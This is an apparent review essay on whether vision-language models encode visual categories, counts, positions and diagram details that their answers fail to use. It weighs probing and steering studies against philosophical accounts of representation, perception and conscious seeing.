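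Even if the bounds are right, they do not show whether the encoded information went unused or was outweighed by other information. They also provide little evidence about categories, because each question named the object. A version of the test for dog breeds could compare the rank of "Pekinese" with the ranks of other breeds, although names that take several tokens would complicate the ranking.

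### Directing attention to the evidence

To test whether the models could use the evidence better, Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text positions to the object. At every layer, they multiplied the attention weights on patches inside the box by about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights so that they again added up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

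The difference suggests that the probe identifies errors that are easier to repair. The 12% may include cases where the probe missed evidence, as well as cases where the answer changed by luck, which is fairly likely with only five to 15 possible answers. But the intervention doesn't show whether the language model had almost ignored the relevant patches or had already used them but given other evidence more weight. Recording how the scores changed with the object's colour, before any increase in attention, would help to tell these apart.

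In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also studied attention, using questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. In the later layers of the language model, VLMs paid more attention to this region than to the rest of the image, even when they answered incorrectly. Liu and colleagues describe this as perceiving the evidence without using it effectively.

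Attention shows where a model gets information but not what information it gets. A VLM could attend to the right line of a receipt and still fail to encode the digits. Most of the questions in this study required reading text in documents, receipts and photographs, so the study offers little direct evidence about object categories.

Liu and colleagues then took the layers that best located the marked regions, averaged their attention over the image, and darkened the parts that received little of it. When the VLMs answered again from the darkened image, the proportion of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points across eight models.

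The smaller LLaVA-NeXT model gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. For technical reasons, Liu and colleagues made the masks for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 from the attention of Qwen2.5-VL. Their gains show that another model's attention can help, but not that either model had located the evidence itself. The four models that used their own attention, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL and two of Gemma 3, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

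Those gains could come from better encoding as well as better use of what is encoded. The mask changes the image before the encoder processes it, and with less clutter the encoder may encode small text that it otherwise would not. Veikherman and colleagues instead increased attention inside the language model, which leaves the encoder's activations unchanged, so any improvement has to come from what the model had already encoded.

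## Comparison cases: position, number, diagrams and missing images

If VLMs often encode more about a picture than their answers reflect, the same gap should appear for properties other than category. Researchers have looked for it in number, position, depth and the arrows in diagrams. Many of their results suggest that the gap exists there too. In others, the encoding itself seems weak, or a model answers better than its encoding appears to allow.

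### Depth and matching points

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with a direct readout of their own vision encoders on six tasks, including judging depth and finding the point in a picture that corresponds to a marked reference point. The encoders did well, but the VLMs often performed near chance (25% when there are four points to choose from).

Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. Probes at every layer of the model were about as accurate as a readout of the encoder, which suggests that information was not lost along the way. Training up to ten extra input vectors to act as a better prompt helped little, so the wording of the question was probably not the main problem. The remaining explanation was that the language model does not use the information it receives. Consistent with this, training the language model alone helped more than training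 any other part of the VLM alone. Before this training, the VLMs' multiple-choice answers partly followed the answers they tended to give without any picture.

Training the language model might help most even if the problem were elsewhere, because it has far more weights to adjust than an encoder or a projection. Still, the result differs from what Zhang, Unell and colleagues found for naming, where training only LLaVA's projection was enough. This may be because naming a flower requires a model to convert activations into a word, while matching two points requires it to compare the activations at one place with those at several others. In the direct readout, the researcher makes that comparison. An encoder can therefore supply all the information needed for the comparison even if no part of the VLM performs it.

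### Number

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, asked four VLMs to count one to nine coloured shapes on a white background. The weakest model, InternVL2-1B, was right 26.5% of the time when the shapes and colours varied. The researchers then trained several kinds of probe to predict the true number from the activations at the end of the question. All but the simplest kind scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

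These probes may have decoded something simpler than number. The shapes had a fixed size and did not overlap, so six squares covered twice as much of the picture as three. A probe that detected only the coloured area could predict the count well. El-Shangiti and colleagues report similar findings for real photographs, where area predicts the count less well, so area is unlikely to explain all the results. Drawings in which three large squares cover the same area as six small ones would be a better test.

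They also steered InternVL2-1B from the count it had given towards the true one:

h′ = h + α · RMS(h) · (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

Here w_true and w_answer are the probe's weights for the two counts, and RMS(h) is the typical size of one number in h. On one set of pictures, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best strength. Random directions of the same length did not help, so the output responds to the direction that the probe found.

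However, the formula includes the true count, which the researchers had to supply. The steering would work just as well on a model that had encoded nothing about the number of shapes, so the additional correct answers don't show that InternVL2-1B had encoded the right number. The steering for the blue banana avoided this problem. The changes to InternVL2-1B may also have been unnaturally large. In a vector of 900 numbers, an α of 30 adds a vector as long as the original, and the experiment used values from 5 to 65. Even with steering, the model got more than half of the pictures wrong.

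In another experiment, a probe predicted when a model had miscounted, and the researchers then told the model that its answer was wrong and asked again. This raised InternVL2-4B's accuracy on one set of pictures from 34.6% to 50.2%. Some corrections could be lucky guesses, because ruling out one of the nine possible numbers leaves eight, and a random guess among those would be right 12.5% of the time. On three of the four sets, InternVL2-1B corrected only 8% to 11% of the errors that the probe caught, which is below the rate expected from guessing and gives no sign that the model had a better count to use. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, which is much harder to explain by guessing.

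### Arrows in diagrams

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues drew simple diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), they report that Qwen3-VL-8B named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time but its direction only 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Linear probes could still decode the direction better than chance from some of the model's activations.

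The evidence for encoding is weaker here than for number. In the vision encoder, the probes for direction stayed close to chance. Yoshida and colleagues also took each layer's main score from the image position with the highest accuracy, which they chose separately for each layout of the nodes. With 200 test diagrams per layout, the best of 100 independent positions would score about 59% by luck. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it could account for a result just above 50%.

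For most properties, the probes' accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that name the nodes. The model may therefore compute some relations only after the question names the nodes. If so, the encoder would be the wrong place to probe for them.

To test whether the model uses the information a probe can read, Yoshida and colleagues took the activations at positions where the probe had succeeded and replaced them with an average. Accuracy on node shape fell by up to 55.7 points more than when they replaced activations at random positions. Accuracy on arrow direction hardly changed, but it was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall. On flowcharts, it was exactly 50.0%, as it would be if the model gave the same answer every time. A strong preference for one answer could hide a real but small effect of the arrow, so measuring the model's scores for "forward" and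 "backward" would have been more informative.

### Coloured grids

The largest gap between a probe and an answer comes from a copying task. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs a square grid of coloured cells and asked them to write it out using one number for each colour. With three colours and a 12 by 12 grid, Qwen3-VL-8B got 34.98% of the cells right, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing. A probe on its encoder got 100% right on a 32 by 32 grid.

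That probe was a small convolutional network, but its task was easy. At 32 by 32, each cell fills exactly one of the encoder's patches, so the probe only had to decode one colour per patch. A probe on the raw pixels could presumably do this too, so the 100% score shows that the encoder kept the colours, but not that it made them easier to decode.

Unlike the probe, the VLM had to write 144 numbers in order without losing its place. Its accuracy generally declined towards the right and bottom of the grid, as one would expect if it gradually lost track of its position. Asking for the colour of a single cell would separate this problem from a failure to use the colours. Not all VLMs have this much difficulty, since Gemini-3-Flash got 99.2% of the cells right on a 12 by 12 grid.

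A comparison within the Qwen3-VL family gives better evidence that the language model limits performance. The 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions have the same type of encoder, yet the larger one copied grids far more accurately. The 2-billion and 4-billion versions have a different encoder. A probe recovered more of a 48 by 48 grid from it than from the larger models' encoder (81.6% of cells against 72.3%), but the smaller models copied grids less accurately.

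### Position

Chandhok and colleagues tested number and position in the same VLMs, using computer-generated scenes. The models had to count one to four objects in the number task, and say whether one object was above, below, left or right of another in the position task. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both tasks.

| Model | Number, encoder probe | Number, text answer | Position, encoder probe | Position, projection probe | Position, text answer |
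|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 96.6% | 82.0% | 50.4% | 57.0% | 26.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.0% | 81.0% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 93.1% | 73.8% | 50.5% | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-7B | 94.4% | 81.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.6% |

The probes were more accurate than the answers on number in every model, but both versions of LLaVA-1.5 answered more accurately than the probes on position. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoders capture position poorly and that LLaVA-1.5's language model partly makes up for this. They point out that only 0.2% of one encoder's training examples described spatial arrangements, compared with about 35% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5.

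A simpler possible reason for the probes' scores of about 50% is that the encoders and probes, unlike the language model, did not receive the question. If a dog is to the left of a bench, the bench is to the right of the dog, so the correct answer depends on which object the question asks about. If the question could ask about either object, a probe could at best detect that the two are side by side and guess between left and right, which would be correct half the time. Probes on all the encoders in the study, including three from models that don't answer in text, scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. The only projection that scored clearly above 50% was InstructBLIP's, which receives the question together with the image.

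The probes also used averaged activations, which discard much of the information about where things are. LLaVA-1.5 must have got the positions from its encoder, its only source of information about the picture. Its language model scored 25.6% without images, so it was not relying on which arrangements are common. The result is better evidence that the probes missed information than that the encoders lacked it.

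### Answers that ignore a blurred region

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* gives a more direct reason to think that encoding is sometimes part of the problem. Its author blurred the part of each image that a question asked about and measured how much this changed the next-word scores. On 83 images, Qwen3-VL-8B's scores hardly changed. Linear probes on the encoders of six VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, distinguished the blurred versions of these images from the originals with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79 (chance is 0.5). The top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of them.

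The probes reached 0.86 to 0.91 on a control set of images where blurring did affect the output. The encoders registered changes that the answers did not reflect, but less clearly than in the control set, so part of the insensitivity may arise before the language model.

The study overstates the size of the gap. It calculates the gap as the probe's accuracy minus the proportion of answers that changed, which gives 0.66 to 0.71. If the encoder carried no information about the blur, the probe would still score 0.5 by chance, so a model whose answers never changed would have a gap of 0.5 even though nothing was encoded.

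The probe also detected blurring, not what the question was about. A model that correctly answers "yes" to a question about a sofa should still say "yes" if the sofa is blurred but recognisable, or if the rest of the room makes a sofa likely. On one set of questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on only 10.5% of the fifth of images where blurring had the least effect.

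### Answers about missing images

A VLM can also give a correct answer about an image it never received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call an answer a "mirage" if the model gives it as though it had seen an image when there was none. They suggest that the model may either work out a likely answer from the question alone or form something like a false picture internally and answer from that. They present this division as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

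Their experiments looked for the same behaviour when the image was present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model had said it couldn't answer. The "mirage-like" label does not establish that the model ignored the image, because a model could use an X-ray and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

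Ben-Levi and colleagues controlled for the content of the question by pairing two phrasings of the same question about the same image that led to different labels. For Qwen3-VL-32B, linear probes on the language model's residual stream predicted the label correctly for 57% to 72% of these answers, depending on the set of questions (chance is 50%). Probes that compared the two answers in a pair reached 76% to 96%.

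Ben-Levi and colleagues found no such signal in the vision encoder. For the matched pairs, this result is expected whatever causes mirages. Both questions in a pair are about the same image, and a standard encoder doesn't receive the question, so its activations would be identical for both.

Mirages complicate the search for encoded categories. If a language model can build a false picture from a question, a probe inside it might detect a Pekinese because the question mentioned a small, flat-faced dog. Probing the encoder, or image positions that come before the question, avoids this problem.

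### When the language model makes up for the encoder

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes another way a model's answers can be better than its visual encoding suggests. In an encoder such as CLIP, self-attention passes information between image patches, so the vector for a patch showing an ear can also reflect the rest of the dog. The researchers disabled some of the self-attention in three VLMs built on CLIP. When this left patches with less information about their surroundings, the language model could largely recover the lost performance.

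The language model was presumably combining evidence spread over many patches. If so, a linear probe on any one patch might fail even when the VLM answers correctly. A VLM's success therefore doesn't show that its encoder had already made the answer easy to decode.

### Whether encoding and answering dissociate in both directions

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a probe of the encoder does better than the model's answers for number but worse for position. This pattern resembles the double dissociation in patients, but the position probe was not given the question, so the two comparisons do not measure the same thing.

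In a VLM of the usual design, an answer can't carry more information about a picture than the encoder's activations do. Everything the language model receives from the picture has passed through the encoder, and by the data processing inequality, later processing can't add information about the picture. An answer can only outperform a particular probe, as with position and the disabled self-attention, or be right for reasons unrelated to the picture, as with mirages. The evidence therefore supports a dissociation in one direction, where the activations encode more about the picture than the answer reflects, and it is stronger for number than for the arrows in diagrams.

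Tangtartharakul and Storrs reported in April 2025 that, on clinical tests, VLMs name objects well but do poorly at low-level and mid-level vision, such as judging the orientation of lines. *Grid2Matrix* calls its finding "digital agnosia", but a VLM that can name a dog but not copy a grid has roughly the opposite problem to a patient with associative agnosia, who can copy a drawing of an object without recognising it.

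The results from the patients and the VLMs suggest that naming objects and reporting visual details can fail separately. The clinical tests measured only the VLMs' answers, so they do not show whether the VLMs failed to encode the information or encoded it but did not use it in their answers.

A cleaner comparison is between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, which have the same encoder but different language models. Their encoder probe results differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, but the smaller model is 7 points better at number and the larger one is 11 points better at position. If these differences also appear in other scenes, they are a double dissociation between two kinds of answer, which a general weakness in the language model's use of images would not explain.

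## Whether encoding a category amounts to seeing it

Suppose a study met every condition for showing that a model encodes a dog's breed and doesn't use it. It is tempting to conclude that the model sees a Pekinese and just doesn't report it. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. A simple decoder can recover the category from the model's activations.
2. Therefore the model represents the category.
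3. The model represents it in perception, and not only in a later judgment.
4. Therefore the model sees the category.

Philosophers dispute every one of these transitions, mostly with people and animals in mind. Three examples help to compare their positions:

- **An unnamed breed.** A classifier trained with the single label "dog" still encodes breeds. Assume that no output uses them, which Yang and colleagues did not test.
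- **An outweighed shape.** ResNet-50 labels a cat with an elephant's skin "Indian elephant", although the cat's shape probably has some effect on its scores.
- **A self-supervised encoder.** DINOv2 encodes many kinds of object but returns no labels.

### From decodable to represented

A representation has a *vehicle*, the internal state that represents something, and a *content*, what that state represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, recommends this distinction to people who study neural networks. A successful probe finds a candidate vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, but does not establish its content. A direction that separates dogs from cats might represent dogs, or only fluffy-looking things.

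In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) discusses a network trained to classify scenes such as hangars and airfields. Researchers reported that it had also learned to detect airplanes. Räz points out that it may have detected shiny tubes with horizontal bars instead, because any set of example images fits more than one description.

Ritchie and colleagues call the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and explain why neuroscientists find it plausible. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, roughly as a neuron does, so the next stage of the brain could presumably extract whatever a linear classifier can. But this doesn't show that it does. In one fMRI study, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion. *Multivariate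 pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* raises four further conceptual objections to the dictum. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of work on artificial networks, also warns that the meaning of a high probe score is less obvious than researchers often assume.

A researcher can inspect the weights of an artificial network's linear head to see whether the head ignores a given direction, and so doesn't have to rely on a resemblance between the probe and the readout. How much this matters depends on what counts as representing a category.

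#### Accounts based on use

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that what a state represents depends on its *consumers*, the parts of a system that respond to it. A honeybee's dance represents the location of nectar because other bees fly where it directs them, and their flight succeeds when there is nectar there.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for a language model to represent a property. The model's activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. A successful probe is evidence that the activations carry the information, while erasure and patching can provide evidence that the model uses it.

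By this standard, the classifier with the unnamed breed does not represent the breed. Harding's use condition also ties representation to a task, so a VLM's activations could represent a person when the question is about people but not when it is about a bicycle.

On Millikan's account, something can be a representation even while its consumer, the process that uses it, is inactive, just as a map in a drawer still represents a city. A model can therefore represent a category that plays no part in one answer if some other process in the model has the job of using it.

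The researcher's probe shouldn't count as a consumer, since every decodable category would then be in use as soon as someone decoded it. A head that a developer attaches permanently does count, because it becomes part of the system. DINOv2 could therefore begin to represent breeds without any change to its activations, which is an odd consequence. A defender of information-based accounts could argue that the new head learns quickly only because the breeds were already there, but explaining the quick learning requires only that the information was usable, which everyone in the dispute can accept.

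#### Accounts based on information and function

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone notices it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that if mental representation consists in carrying information, probes are directly relevant to it and nothing special prevents a network from representing the world. On the most minimal version of this account, the categories are represented in all three examples, and also in the original image file. Requiring the information to be easy to decode would exclude most image files, but representation would then depend on which decoders count as simple.

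Information alone also can't explain how a representation could be wrong. Suppose a few odd-looking Shih-Tzus produce the activations typical of Pekinese. If these activations represent whatever they reliably indicate, they represent "Pekinese or odd-looking Shih-Tzu", and they are never wrong. Fred Dretske, the main source of information-based accounts, held that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. To allow for mistakes, he proposed that a state represents a category if it has the function of indicating that category. Learning can give a state this function by connecting it to behaviour because of what it indicates.

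Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, groups Dretske with Millikan as theorists who define representations by what they do. Duede considers it trivial that deep networks have representations in this sense. Even if that is right about networks as a whole, it doesn't settle which categories a particular network represents.

Dretske's account depends on a model's training history, so it can lead to different conclusions from accounts based on current use. LLaVA's CLIP encoder, for example, learned partly from captions that name breeds. Training probably strengthened some activations because they distinguish breeds. If so, those activations have the function of indicating breeds even when LLaVA's language model doesn't use them, just as a smoke detector keeps its function after someone cuts the wire to its alarm.

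The classifier trained only on "dog" is harder to assess. A unit that responds to flat faces may have helped the network during training, but the training error depended only on whether the network answered "dog". On the most natural reading, the unit acquired the function of indicating dogs, and its information about Pekinese is a by-product. Philosophers still disagree about a similar case, whether the visual system of a frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things, represents flies, food or moving specks.

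DINOv2 learned partly by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Encoding the category "dog" would help it match a crop of a dog's ear with a crop of its paw, but so would encoding the colour of the fur or the light in the room. Whether DINOv2's category information acquired a function depends on which of these reduced the training error.

#### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

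Harding includes misrepresentation among her three conditions because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to her other two but drops this one because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. ResNet-50's error on the cat image supports this objection. The model may represent the cat's shape correctly and still give the wrong answer because it gives texture more weight.

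The possibility of error still helps in judging whether a classifier represents a breed that its outputs don't name. If no output uses the breed and training never rewarded the network for distinguishing it, then when a Shih-Tzu produces the activations typical of a Pekinese, this is a mistake only by the researcher's labels. That seems the best reason to say that such a classifier encodes the breed without representing it.

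### Whether human vision represents kinds

If human vision represented only colours, shapes and similar properties, and people identified dogs and pine trees by judgment, it would be doubtful even for people that encoding a category amounts to seeing it. Bayne (2009), in *Perception and the Reach of Phenomenal Content*, calls those who limit visual experience to such low-level properties "conservatives" and their opponents "liberals".

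In *Against the Conceptualist Argument against Sensory Liberalism*, Sacchi (2025) separates two claims in the dispute, that perceptual states represent kinds of thing and that these kinds affect what the experience is like. According to Sacchi, most conservatives accept the claim about representation and deny the one about experience. For example, the conservative Michael Tye allows that people see objects as coins and telescopes, but he doesn't think that being a coin is part of how the experience feels.

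#### Siegel's contrast argument

Susanna Siegel argues for the liberal view from what happens when someone learns to recognise a kind of thing by sight, such as a pine tree. Helton's *Recent Issues in High-Level Perception* gives a version about mandolins. Suppose you start work with an instrument maker and can't tell a mandolin from a lute. After some months you can tell them apart at a glance, and mandolins seem to look different from before. The first claim in the argument is that the best explanation for this difference is that only your later state represents the instrument as a mandolin. The second is that this later state is a visual experience and not a thought. If both claims are right, you now see the instrument *as* a mandolin.

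Critics reply that mandolins may just have come to feel familiar. Siegel answers with a dilemma. If the feeling represents the mandolin as familiar, it must be some kind of thought. But it persists when you have good evidence that the object isn't a mandolin, so it isn't an ordinary belief. No other conscious thought seems to be present either. If the feeling represents nothing, it shouldn't conflict with any belief, yet people are confused when someone they believe they have never met seems familiar.

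Helton doubts that this holds for every feeling of familiarity. A stranger might remind you strongly of a dead aunt without confusing you. Another objection is that experts attend to different parts of the instrument than novices do, which would change their experience without making it represent the instrument as a mandolin. Tye discusses a similar change, in how French sounds to someone who has learned it, and attributes it partly to clearer boundaries between words and to changes in emotion and imagery.

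Nobody can compare a vision encoder's experiences before and after training, but researchers can use a functional version of the argument by testing whether learning a category changes the encoder's activations or only later processing. When Zhang, Unell and colleagues taught LLaVA to name flowers and cars, only the projection from its encoder to its language model changed, much as a person might learn the name for a difference they could already see. Training the encoder as well could change its activations, but the change might only reflect greater sensitivity to low-level features, such as the outline of a mandolin's body.

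### Associative agnosia

Bayne supports the liberal view with the case of a patient with associative agnosia, which Rubens and Benson reported in 1971. The patient made excellent copies of drawings but often couldn't say what they showed. Shown a stethoscope, he called it "a long cord with a round thing at the end" and asked whether it could be a watch. He recognised objects immediately by touch, so he hadn't lost his knowledge of what they were. He could also match drawings of objects that he couldn't identify, but he couldn't group drawings by kind unless he could name what they showed.

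Bayne argues that the patient's visual experience had very probably changed. The patient could still process shapes, so what he had lost was the perception of categories. Bayne concludes that categories must be part of normal visual experience.

Hansen (2018), in *Perception of High-Level Content and the Argument from Associative Agnosia*, agrees that the experiences differ but holds that the best explanation is compatible with the low-level view. According to the case report, the patient sometimes failed to match patterns because he treated flaws in the paper or ink as part of the pattern, so his perception of shape may not have been entirely normal, even though he made excellent copies.

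#### Block's version of the argument

The agnosia argument is easier to defend if it starts with representation rather than experience. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) first uses agnosia to argue only that normal perception represents categories, consciously or not. He then uses theories of consciousness to argue that such representations can be conscious. This avoids Robert Briscoe's objection to Bayne that anyone who denies that categories affect experience will also deny that the patient has lost that kind of experience.

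Some agnosias are so specific that a general problem with shape can't easily explain them. Block mentions an engineering geologist who could no longer recognise the digits 2 to 9 but still recognised 0, 1 and letters. He invented replacement symbols and set up his computer to display them so he could keep working.

Block's first step still leaves open whether the patient has lost the visual category or only its connection to the rest of what he knows, a question that also arises in covert recognition. If he has lost only the connection, agnosia would be an example of a category that is encoded but unused. Indirect tests like those given to PH could show whether some category information survives.

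Erasing category directions in a vision encoder would imitate the loss of the category. If the model could no longer name or sort objects but could still match their outlines, it would resemble a person with associative agnosia. This result would show that the model's category information was separable from its shape information. Chandhok and colleagues probed their VLMs without erasing anything, so they did not test this.

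### Adaptation as a marker of perception

People can tell gazelles from lions by sight. Christopher Hill argues that this doesn't require vision to represent either kind, because representing clusters of low-level properties that usually go with each animal would be enough. He cites Chang and Tsao, who found that the responses of neurons in face-sensitive areas of monkeys' brains were approximately weighted sums of 50 measurements of a face.

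Block replies that the measurements weren't low-level. The researchers placed markers by hand on features such as the eyes and hairline, and most of the resulting measurements combined several parts of the face. In any case, finding the simpler properties from which the brain builds a category doesn't show that the brain fails to represent the category.

The same disagreement arises about linear probes, which also take a weighted sum of features. One person can say the probe has detected the breed, while another says it has detected a flat face, long hair and short legs.

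Block thinks that people can recognise some categories without perceiving them. For instance, he thinks one can visually recognise a pipe wrench without seeing it as a pipe wrench. He therefore needs evidence that separates perceiving a category from judging that something belongs to it, and he relies especially on *adaptation*. After someone has stared at a fearful face for a minute, an ambiguous face looks angrier. Judgments don't usually shift this way. When people rated the attractiveness of a series of paintings, their ratings moved towards the previous rating rather than away from it. Many adaptation effects are also confined to one part of the visual field, which would be strange for a judgment.

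An experiment by Susilo and colleagues shows how adaptation can also separate high-level from low-level perception. Staring at something elongated makes later things look squatter. If the visual system processed faces only as shapes, a stretched face should affect a letter T as much as it affects another face. Only 8% of the effect was specific to faces when the faces were upside down, compared with 55% when they were upright. The visual system seems to process an upright face as more than a collection of shapes, although the low-level share of the effect was also large.

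Helton suggests that thought might adapt as perception does. Thinking about large houses, for example, might make an ordinary house seem small. Block answers that known contrast effects in judgment don't follow the detailed patterns of perceptual adaptation, such as its dependence on how far apart the two stimuli are.

#### Applying the markers to an encoder

A standard image encoder processes each picture independently, so earlier pictures can't alter its activations for later ones. Because it doesn't adapt to colours or tilted lines either, its failure to adapt to faces isn't evidence about categories in particular. If a VLM's encoder handles each photograph separately, but the VLM's answer about one photograph changes after it has received another, the change must arise after the encoder.

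A researcher could add temporary fatigue to an encoder, so that units respond less after they have been active. After the encoder has processed many images of Pekinese, a probe might then be less likely to classify an ambiguous dog as a Pekinese, even when its colour and outline differ from theirs. Hermann, Yang, Chandhok and their colleagues did not look for such effects in their probing experiments. A positive result would help show what the units encode, but it would be weaker evidence of perception than the same result in people, because the researcher would have built the adaptation in.

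Another of Block's arguments applies more easily to vision models. After people tap quickly with a finger, they judge both clouds of dots and series of flashes to be less numerous. The two effects are almost the same size, although dots and flashes have little in common at a low level. Block concludes that perception represents number itself. Goh and colleagues' units in CLIP pass a comparable test, since they respond both to a picture of a thing and to its written name. But reading the word "spider" isn't seeing a spider, so a unit that responds to both might be closer to a concept than to a perception.

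Sacchi describes a rougher criterion that philosophers also use. A perceivable property strikes a person immediately and involuntarily, and thinking about it doesn't make it go away. In a typical VLM, the encoder never receives the question, so its activations automatically meet a version of this criterion. But a plain classifier computes its final label just as automatically, so the label would count as perceptual too. Nothing in such a network corresponds to a judgment that could overrule perception. Models without a separate encoder have no obvious border between perception and judgment. For many models, the claim that they represent a category "in perception" therefore doesn't yet have a clear meaning.

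### Whether seeing a dog as a dog takes a concept

Block thinks that perception can sort things into categories without concepts, by which he means representations that play a role in thought and reasoning. Berger and Rosenthal, in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, disagree about kinds of object. In their view, people perceive colours and shapes through *mental qualities*, the properties of mental states that let them tell one stimulus from another, but seeing a dog as a dog requires both these qualities and the concept of a dog, the same concept people use to think about dogs.

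Michelle Montague also holds that perceiving kinds requires concepts. She infers that the resulting experience is partly cognitive. Sacchi rejects that inference and argues that a liberal can treat the experience as purely sensory.

Berger and Rosenthal's account fits how we ordinarily talk about unfamiliar breeds. Someone who has never heard of Pekinese can notice that one looks different from a Shih-Tzu, but we wouldn't normally say that they see it as a Pekinese. An encoder whose activations separate the two breeds is at best in a similar position. Berger and Rosenthal define mental qualities by their role in discrimination, not by how they feel, so the encoder might have something like the qualitative part of perception while still lacking the concept of a Pekinese.

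What counts as a concept in a network is also open to dispute. Räz proposes an undemanding standard, under which a network has a concept if it has certain abilities, and it need not be conscious. It must sort examples correctly and capture some of the relations between concepts, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. A VLM's language model could meet this standard for "Pekinese" through text alone.

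It remains unclear whether a picture of a Pekinese activates what the language model encodes about the breed. Ashok and colleagues found failures of factual recall which suggest that a model can name what is in a picture without fully connecting the picture to the concept. LLaVA's difficulty with breeds is more basic. LLaVA may have both components that Berger and Rosenthal require, an encoder that distinguishes the breed and a language model with something like the concept, but lack the interaction between them.

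### Functional seeing and conscious experience

"Seeing" can mean two things. In a functional sense, a system sees a category if it detects the category from light and can use it to guide what it does. In the sense that matters most to Bayne and Siegel, seeing is a conscious experience, meaning there is something it is like to have it.

Functional seeing doesn't guarantee conscious seeing, even in people. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can discriminate objects in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing, a condition called *blindsight*. In *masked priming*, a picture appears too briefly for people to notice it but still affects how they respond to the next one. Berger and Rosenthal cite both as cases of unconscious perceptual discrimination. Covert face recognition may be another case.

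Probe results do not show that a model sees a category even in the functional sense, which requires that the model can use the category. Evidence of use would show at most that the model is comparable to a person with blindsight. Showing that it consciously sees the category would require a theory of what makes a perceptual state conscious.

Block compares several theories of what makes a perception conscious. According to the *global workspace* theory, the content of a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for reasoning and report. Block favours a theory on which repeated loops of activity within visual areas are enough, given certain background conditions, which probably include intact connections to deeper parts of the brain. Both theories require something beyond the content itself. For example, neuroscientists broadly agree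 that an area called MT+ provides the content of motion experiences, but they don't agree on what else has to happen for someone to experience motion. A probe can at best measure the content, not whether this further requirement is met.

The two theories also disagree about whether a state that no later process uses can be conscious. It can't be if broadcasting is necessary, but if local loops are enough, it might be conscious without reaching the systems for reasoning and report. The standard encoders discussed here pass activations forward once and have no such loops, so even the local-loop theory gives little reason to think their unused encodings are conscious.

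Behavioural markers also don't establish that a model sees a category it encodes. In people, adaptation to the identity of a face disappeared when researchers used a distracting image to keep the face out of awareness, while adaptation to tilt survived. Face adaptation may therefore be a sign of conscious perception in humans. It would not be such a sign in an encoder with artificial fatigue, because the fatigue would produce adaptation with or without awareness.

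Whether a model consciously sees categories may be the same question as whether it consciously sees anything. Block argues that whatever makes representations of motion conscious would very likely do the same for representations of faces. Jesse Prinz disagrees because he thinks only intermediate-level representations, such as those of surfaces and shapes, can be conscious. If Block is right, anyone asking whether a model experiences a dog as a Pekinese should first ask whether it experiences colour, and a breed probe can't answer that.

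### Verdicts on the three examples

The positions differ most about the unnamed breed and the self-supervised encoder, where no output uses the category.

| Position | Unnamed breed | Outweighed shape | Self-supervised encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying information is enough | Represented | Represented | Represented |
| Function acquired in training (Dretske) | Probably represents only "dog" | Represented | Depends on what reduced the training error |
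| Use by the system (Harding, Ritchie and colleagues) | Not represented | Represented, if the shape affects the scores | Not represented until something uses it |
| Low-level view of experience (Tye) | Breed not part of any experience | Shape could be, "cat" could not | Colours and shapes could be, kinds could not |
| High-level perception (Block) | Possible, but needs evidence beyond a probe | Same | Same |
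| Kinds require concepts (Berger and Rosenthal) | Discriminated, not seen as a Pekinese | Discriminated, not seen as a cat | Discriminated, not seen as any kind |
| Conscious seeing | Not shown by probes | Not shown by probes | Not shown by probes |

Some of these verdicts extend the theories well beyond the cases philosophers designed them for. Block says his evidence applies most clearly to actual creatures that perceive, and that he is less certain about robots. Tye and Prinz describe human experience, so the table shows what their views would allow if a network had experiences at all.

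The case for seeing is weakest when a model encodes a breed but doesn't name it. The model represents the breed only if carrying information about it is enough, and by that standard the photograph represents the breed too. The case is stronger for a self-supervised encoder, because developers intend others to build on its activations, but it depends on what those others attach to the encoder.

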